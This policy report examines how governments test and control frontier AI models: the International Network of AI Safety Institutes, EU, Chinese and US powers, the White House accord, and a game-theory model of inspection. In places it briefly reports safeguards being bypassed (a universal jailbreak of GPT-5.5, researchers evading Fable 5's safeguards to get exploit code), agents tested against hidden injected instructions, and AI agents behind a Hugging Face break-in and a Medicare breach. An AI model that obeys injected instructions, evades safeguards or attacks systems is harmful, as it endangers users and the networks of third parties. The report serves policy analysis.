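The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which tries to get national institutes to measure AI capabilities in the same way, began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the meeting, delegates pledged $11 million for research, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), but the money was for protection against fraud and sexual deepfakes, not for measuring dangerous capabilities. The institutes are small, with an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard's *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026).

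The members have published three joint exercises. They used a single open model from Meta for the first, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this exercise a proof of concept. The two later exercises took place in 2025, and the papers about them came out in January 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
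| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Main subject | General knowledge and reasoning | Safeguards in different languages | Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed models, open and closed |
| Languages | Up to 14 in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Main result | Much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | Agents less safe than chatbots |

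*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. An automated judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing setups, a small but useful step towards finding out whether two institutes would get the same result.

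In July, the agents had to refuse malicious requests, ignore harmful instructions hidden in files and web pages, and complete innocent tasks safely. One model did this 46% of the time on average and the other 23%. The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

A Canadian analysis shows how easily people could misread such results. In tests of data leaks, the weaker model was safer in Farsi than in English. The analysts thought this was probably because it was bad at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

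None of this work was meant to establish whether a particular model is dangerous. The reports on both 2025 exercises state that the methods mattered more than the results, and none of the published exercises tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. Britain and the United States assessed particular frontier models as a pair. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, in July 2026. These assessments are more useful to a government worried about dangerous capabilities, but they involved only two of the ten members.

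Members also have unequal roles within the Network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of all three exercises and finds that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them. The records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so lack of money doesn't fully explain this. A country that has only reviewed another institute's output may not be able to check a disputed result for itself.

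### What the members have agreed on

In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Two members had already dropped the word. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name, and in June 2025 the Trump administration had turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

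AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that the members agreed evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled which elicitation work to prioritise, how much to publish about dangerous results, how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it, or whether an evaluation should start from a threat model. Evaluations that only measure performance on public tests may not need one, but a body for measuring dangerous capabilities would need to agree on this early.

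The Network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, improve elicitation step by step and keep proper records. Its recommendations are meant mainly for outside evaluators. The members also published separate papers on some of the open questions. The Canadian institute, for example, argued for openness about methods but for withholding details that could help someone misuse a model. Guidance on agents is still to come, although agents were behind both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face break-in.

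### Who decides what evaluators see

An institute can test an open model as soon as it is public, because anyone can download it. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release or without safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August 2024 agreements with the American institute covered access before and after release, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that they were not legally binding.

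The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what can go wrong even when the developer cooperates. AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model for cyberattacks. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards in general, not just for one request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may well have worked, but AISI's result applied to an unreleased version, and the evidence for the released one came from OpenAI and testers working for it.

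The developer's own government can also block access. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities judged them secure. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

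Britain is a close American ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, yet it needed a minister's lobbying and, by his account, a summit with the King to regain access. Kenya or Australia would probably find it harder. Britain and the United States both belong to the Network, but this made no obvious difference. The American government also has powers over where companies may release their models, which further weakens a foreign institute's position.

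An institute that depends on a developer for access may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the developer, for fear of not getting the next model. There is no good evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and it published both its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and its own security incident. But Adan and colleagues count freedom from this pressure as part of an evaluation's independence, and a legal right of access would protect that freedom better than a developer's goodwill.

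### Chinese evaluators outside the Network

China is not a member, although its companies build the strongest open models. Chinese institutions do similar work separately. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. That July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and Western models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and put no model in the red zone. Companies must also complete a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. This duty is stronger than any in Britain, but the assessment mostly covers prohibited content.

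The two sides have unequal access to each other's models. AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 without permission because its developer had published it, and they found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. A Chinese institute has no comparable way to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. There is also no agreed way to compare a yellow rating from Shanghai with a result from AISI. CAISI would be an awkward partner in creating one, because its mandate includes assessing "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

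### The Network and the six conditions

The Network at best partly meets three of the six conditions. It has outlasted changes of government in several member countries, including the United States, but it is not based on a treaty, and the American institute did not take part in the July 2025 exercise. Its members have staff and budgets, while Britain took on the job of coordinating the Network for 2026. The best-practice guide begins to set out an agreed method.

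The Network does not meet the conditions on access, reporting or response. If AISI found that an unreleased model could take over well-defended computer networks, it could choose whether to tell the other nine members, within the terms it had accepted from the developer. An agreement to accept each other's test results would go further, but the Network's guidance does not create one.

### Is it too early to institutionalise measurement?

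Some of the evidence above supports waiting. Test scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and automated judges often disagree with people. AISI's hardest test had a setup error, and models solved it in a year in which AISI had expected none to. If governments had written Zero Energy into a treaty as the official test, they would already need a new one. A poor official test could also be worse than none, because a developer could cite a pass as proof that its model was safe.

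The usual reply is that permanent institutions get better at measurement as they work on it. Adan and colleagues argue that short-term projects are a poor basis for independent evaluation, which needs teams that can build expertise and follow models through successive versions. The Network's exercises offer some support for this view. After problems with its automated judge in February 2025, it used two judges in July and had human reviewers record more about each answer.

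Older kinds of measurement developed in a similar way. In 1875, 17 countries signed the Metre Convention and set up a permanent bureau near Paris to maintain standards of length and mass. Governments have since replaced the metal bar that defined the metre, first with a wavelength of light and then with the distance light travels in a fixed time. The convention survived because the bureau did not depend on one way of defining the metre. The comparison makes measuring AI look easier than it is, because there is more reason to hide an AI system's capabilities than there was to hide the length of a metre.

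The objection is strongest against tying an automatic penalty or a licence to a particular score, and much weaker against giving evaluators permanent staff, secure funding and a right of access, which they need whichever test turns out to be best. Waiting for the science to mature also makes sense only if someone is doing the work in the meantime. By October 2026 the Network had published no joint exercise more recent than July 2025, so its members had not jointly tested whether their methods still worked on newer models.

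## Controlling dangerous models: who can act on a test result

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest test network. AISI could measure this capability and advise OpenAI on what to do next, but it could not order OpenAI to do anything.

Control here means the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of what a test showed. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, but this was not control in that sense, because the authority acted over privacy and did not test what the model could do.

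Developers have the most control over their own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted its researchers' access to it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which is meant to trigger a pause in development. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it agreed.

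Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no government or company, not even the developer, can recall the copies. The points below about withdrawing models therefore apply only to models that developers keep on their own or their partners' computers.

### The United States in June and July 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

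The final order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American drug regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June that required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

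American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government acted after learning of a test in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

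Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it because the other models were already available. If the company is right, the government withdrew a model over something that weaker models could already do. But the government had not published a capability threshold, so nobody could show that it had misapplied one. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a clear statutory process.

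On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The American testing institute, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of both. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

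Meanwhile the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), Altman wrote to staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices reportedly made the decision. OpenAI split the release into restricted tiers, and by late July it had released a version called GPT-5.6 Sol.

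Hashim concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing regime with no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release, though he still thought it was good that the government was acting at all. Both points seem right. The episode shows that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn within hours, which many people had doubted, but it doesn't show that the government can pick the right model. In early August, officials met the main AI companies to clear up the confusion. The resulting rulebook stayed private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

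### What this meant abroad

Users in every other country lost Fable 5 without warning and got it back when the US government allowed it. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to withdraw the model to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Britain had no part in that decision. Anthropic's description of the directive mentions no exception for the staff of allied governments.

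Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign partners did, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for partners at home and abroad. The partners were using the model for cyber defence, so a measure meant to reduce the danger from foreigners also took a tool away from foreign defenders. The measure affected Americans too. Hashim cites reports that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute, and Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government, calling the harm to its business "existential".

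The decision had international effects, but no international process produced it. Other governments could neither reverse it nor demand the evidence for it. A government that thought Fable 5 was too dangerous got protection it had not asked for, but could not have kept it in place worldwide after 1 July.

### The European Union's powers

The EU is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no international process exists. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries, and the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. Developers must also secure these models and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

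The Act then gives the Commission a series of powers over the developer:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must give access, which can include source code.
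3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which can lead to an evaluation. On paper, a test result in Europe can lead to a model being withdrawn.

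In early December 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers had been in force for only four months. Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In summer 2026 the EU finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that deferred parts of the Act, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The delays mainly affect high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and not the rules for general-purpose models.

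The EU's methods for assessing models are less developed than its powers to control them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still no harmonised European standard for general-purpose models. The most detailed rules are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta has refused to sign. The paper also cites a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its job. The office buys in some expertise, for example from the evaluation group METR, which is helping it develop methods for assessing loss of control.

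Even so, the EU's arrangement comes closer to meeting the six conditions than any other for frontier AI. It has a lasting mandate, permanent staff, a right of access and an agreed response. If "international" means "involving several states", the EU already has an institutionalised international process for controlling dangerous models.

The Act's main weakness is its limited reach. Australia and Kenya can't oblige the AI Office to investigate a model on their behalf. The Act excludes national security, and it does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A model that the Commission removes from the European market can still run elsewhere, and an agent on a server in Texas can still attack a hospital in Lyon. The Commission also could not have kept Fable 5 available to Europeans in June, because the Act doesn't let it require a company to offer a model.

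### China's rules

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 19, providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical support. Article 21 lets the authorities suspend a service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. Article 20 provides for technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

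Chinese regulators therefore have a right of access and the power to stop a service, and they can use both before a public launch. The national standard for their assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. But the questions cover risks such as content that threatens state power, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights, so a model could do very well on them and also be excellent at breaking into networks.

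Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China, so the Measures don't cover a laboratory's internal models. Given the state's power over companies, Chinese officials could almost certainly stop such a model if they learned about it and wanted to, but the Measures set no capability threshold at which officials must stop a model. Because many leading Chinese developers publish their models for download, suspending a service in China would do little to control copies abroad.

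### What the White House accord obliges companies to do

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and sounding optimistic.

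The accord has four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

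The signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the American committee that screens foreign investments for security risks says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. According to the article, the firmer "will" appears only in the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

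That judgment is slightly too harsh. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that made no attempt to set up the four layers would be breaking a public promise, and might face a claim that it had misled its customers.

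But a company can keep this promise without giving anyone else control. It chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. The accord contains no capability threshold and no commitment to delay or withdraw a model. Its nearest equivalent is a promise to fix "issues", and the company decides what counts as one. The signatories don't promise to send the audit results to any government. In the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), companies had promised the Biden administration to work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities.

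The external audits could still be useful. An auditor who noticed that a company had barely tried to elicit a model's cyber capabilities could warn the board in writing, which would make it harder for directors to approve a release. The accord also leaves room to turn the four layers into law later.

### Twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer

Most governments have neither the US government's power over the developers nor the EU's large market. Schwab and colleagues studied the measures in place in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence in AI, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, often using an AI model to help find and classify provisions. They checked each entry against the source and asked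 outside experts to verify the findings for each jurisdiction.

The researchers looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, imposing and monitoring prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, were binding and in force, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, only about eight, or roughly 6%, name a monitor other than the party they regulate. The study's 14% figure for monitoring is easy to misquote because it gives those eight as a share of the about 56 prohibitions (44%) that address detection. The others in that group mostly leave the regulated party to monitor itself or don't specify a monitor. The remaining 56% of prohibitions don't address how breaches would be detected.

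The few outside monitors include police in Taiwan, a returning officer in Singapore and a ministry that buys AI systems in Japan, and none is an AI safety institute. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. AISI, for example, has no statutory mandate.

Most of the prohibitions would not help anyone act on a dangerous test result, even if someone monitored compliance. Ninety ban a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 concern what a system can do. One addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

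The study probably understates governments' power. It leaves out defence and national security, where a government would be most likely to deal with a dangerous model, and it records what texts require rather than what happens in practice. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The paper is also a working draft with at least one inconsistency. Its abstract lists only the EU as imposing a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, while a later section adds South Korea. This discrepancy makes little difference to the findings for the other 18 jurisdictions.

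### An undisclosed model under each regime

Take again the American laboratory whose unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, and suppose that the company has told nobody outside.

The June executive order allows the company to tell the federal government but doesn't require it to. In a similar case, Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, a commentator quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Even if officials found out, export controls would be an odd tool, because they could bar the laboratory's foreign employees from using the model but not its American ones.

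California's SB 53 does more here than any of the other rules. Large frontier developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state could learn of the danger this way, though perhaps weeks late and in the company's own words. It may pass the summary to the federal government, but the law gives it no power to switch the model off.

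The EU might know that the model exists if its training crossed the compute threshold. But the duty to notify the Commission applies only to models meant for the European market, and the notification need not include the test result. The AI Office could demand the evidence, run its own evaluation and require a withdrawal if the company later released the model in Europe, but it would have little basis for acting if the company never did.

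| Regime | Must the company disclose the result? | Who else could stop the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order and export controls | No | The federal government, in part, if it found out |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in a periodic summary | Nobody under this law |
| EU AI Act | Not before release in the EU | The Commission, after release and only in the EU |
| China's Interim Measures, for a Chinese laboratory | Not for an internal model | Nobody under these rules, though the state has other powers |
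| AISI and similar institutes | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | Only to its own board and auditor | Nobody |

Under the accord, the auditor and the board committee might well learn of the result, and the board could order the company to stop using the model. The accord doesn't require the auditor or the committee to tell a government, even if they think the company is making a serious mistake.

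Most of these rules take effect when a company releases a model or offers it to the public. But the model behind the Medicare breach was unreleased, and so was one of the two behind the Hugging Face break-in.

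## Why states and companies have not agreed to a common process

No rule now in force lets a foreign government examine a model inside an American laboratory before its release, or stop the company from using it there. A common explanation has three premises:

1. Only a few states host the companies that build frontier models.
2. Those states expect to gain by keeping their knowledge and their freedom of action.
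3. Nobody else can compel them.

If all three are true, no process with a right of access will arise, however many other governments want one. Chatham House, a research institute in London, makes a longer version of this argument and thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis. The short version fits the events of 2026 fairly well, though secrecy now looks less valuable than the argument assumes.

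### Where the models come from

The United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, according to Chatham House. Open-weight models and the chip supply chain might still spread power over frontier models more widely.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, known as weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* points out that, by Moonshot's own account, K3 was not at the frontier. If open models were as capable as the best closed ones, dangerous capabilities would be widely available, and nobody would need a right of access to test for them. But the article predicted that Chinese companies would stop publishing their best models once these became dangerous, probably by January 2027, because attackers could also use them against Chinese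 networks.

Open models affect the control of dangerous capabilities more than their early detection. A new capability still appears first in a few laboratories, where only an inspector with access could find it. Once someone publishes a model with that capability, an agreement that covers only those laboratories can no longer contain it.

The chip supply chain runs through several countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle set conditions on frontier AI, but the United States has used the supply chain as leverage the most. It restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit exports of chip-making equipment in 2023.

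On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

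This power may not last. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, told investors that its exclusion from the Chinese data-centre market had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Chips are also awkward to bargain with. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between experts who think a safety dialogue requires tight export controls and those who think it requires looser ones.

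### What the United States and China say they want

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". His reason, as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), was that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

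The American position makes sense from the US government's point of view. The government can already act against its own companies, as it did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. An international rule would add little to that power and would let foreigners question how the government uses it.

China sounds much more supportive of global rules. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

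None of these statements offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. No Chinese official has said this, but China's own proposal for an international body is consistent with it.

China first proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. The United States did not sign. The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries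 sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

WAICO could eventually gain a lasting mandate and permanent staff. But its published aims don't mention testing models or examining laboratories, and China is the only member with leading frontier developers. It looks more like a way to spread Chinese technology and influence than to check that technology. At the same conference, Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries. Both governments are offering other countries the use of AI but not the right to inspect it.

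### Why two states would both stay closed

A simple game shows why two states might refuse inspection even if both would be better off with it. Each state chooses whether to open its laboratories to inspectors or keep them closed. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for that state.

| | State B opens | State B stays closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A opens | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
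| State A stays closed | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B opens, A gets 3 by opening and 4 by staying closed. If B stays closed, A gets 0 by opening and 1 by staying closed. A therefore does better by staying closed whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both stay closed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had opened. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither government is hostile or thinks that AI is safe.

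Now suppose they have agreed to open, and one of them considers hiding a laboratory. The other detects this with probability p, and detection costs the cheat a loss L, for example through sanctions. Hiding is then worth 4 − pL on average, while honesty is worth 3. Opening is stable when:

4 − pL ≤ 3, or pL ≥ 1

Detection must succeed at least half the time if L = 2, and at least a quarter of the time if L = 4. If L is less than 1, even detection that always succeeds won't keep a state honest. How inspectors could detect violations often enough without exposing secrets is a separate, partly technical problem.

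Detection helps to keep an agreement but does not start one, because a closed state breaks no promise before an agreement exists and so suffers no loss. A state that opens alone still gets a payoff of 0, so the two governments have to open together.

The value of being the only closed state matters at least as much as detection. A government that believes whoever wins AI wins everything might put that value at 10 instead of 4. The condition then becomes pL ≥ 7, which is impossible with L = 2. At a value of 3.5, detection would need to succeed only a quarter of the time. Trump's speech is therefore a bad sign for inspection, even if the technology for it works perfectly.

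Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which can help. Suppose each opens for as long as the other does, and closes for good after being cheated. Let q be the chance that there is another round. Honesty is worth 3/(1 − q) in total, while cheating is worth 4 now plus 1 in each later round:

3/(1 − q) ≥ 4 + q/(1 − q), which gives q ≥ 1/3

Openness can be stable without sanctions if each side always notices cheating before the next round. But a government that expects to win permanently in this round doesn't care about the next one.

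The model leaves out the fact that governments don't own most of the laboratories, so opening them to inspection requires laws that bind companies. It also treats the two states as equals, although the United States is ahead and so has more secrets to lose. Nor does it include the possibility of inspections that cover only one capability, such as help with biological weapons.

If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f, honesty is worth only 3 − fL and the condition becomes (p − f)L ≥ 1. With L = 2 and a 10% rate of false accusations, detection must succeed at least 60% of the time.

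### Incidents and a hotline

The incidents of 2026 count against the idea that secrecy is an advantage. An agent running on one American company's models broke into another American company, Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach for about 55 days, and a government can't benefit from knowledge that its own companies don't have.

In the game, incidents like these lower the value of both sides staying closed. This makes an agreement more attractive, but until that value falls below 0, a state still does better by staying closed than by opening alone.

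American and Chinese officials have resumed talks on AI. Their previous dialogue was in May 2024, and a two-year freeze followed, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said then that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in September.

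At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

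The channel is more like the nuclear hotline of 1963 than an inspection system. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is meant for serious incidents, so a dangerous test result in a laboratory might never be shared through it. Each side can join without giving up anything it values, as the main explanation would predict.

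Bessent's other plan is harder to explain that way. On 10 November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be the start of an agreed method, but it would not give either side the other's test results.

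After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the same summit, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

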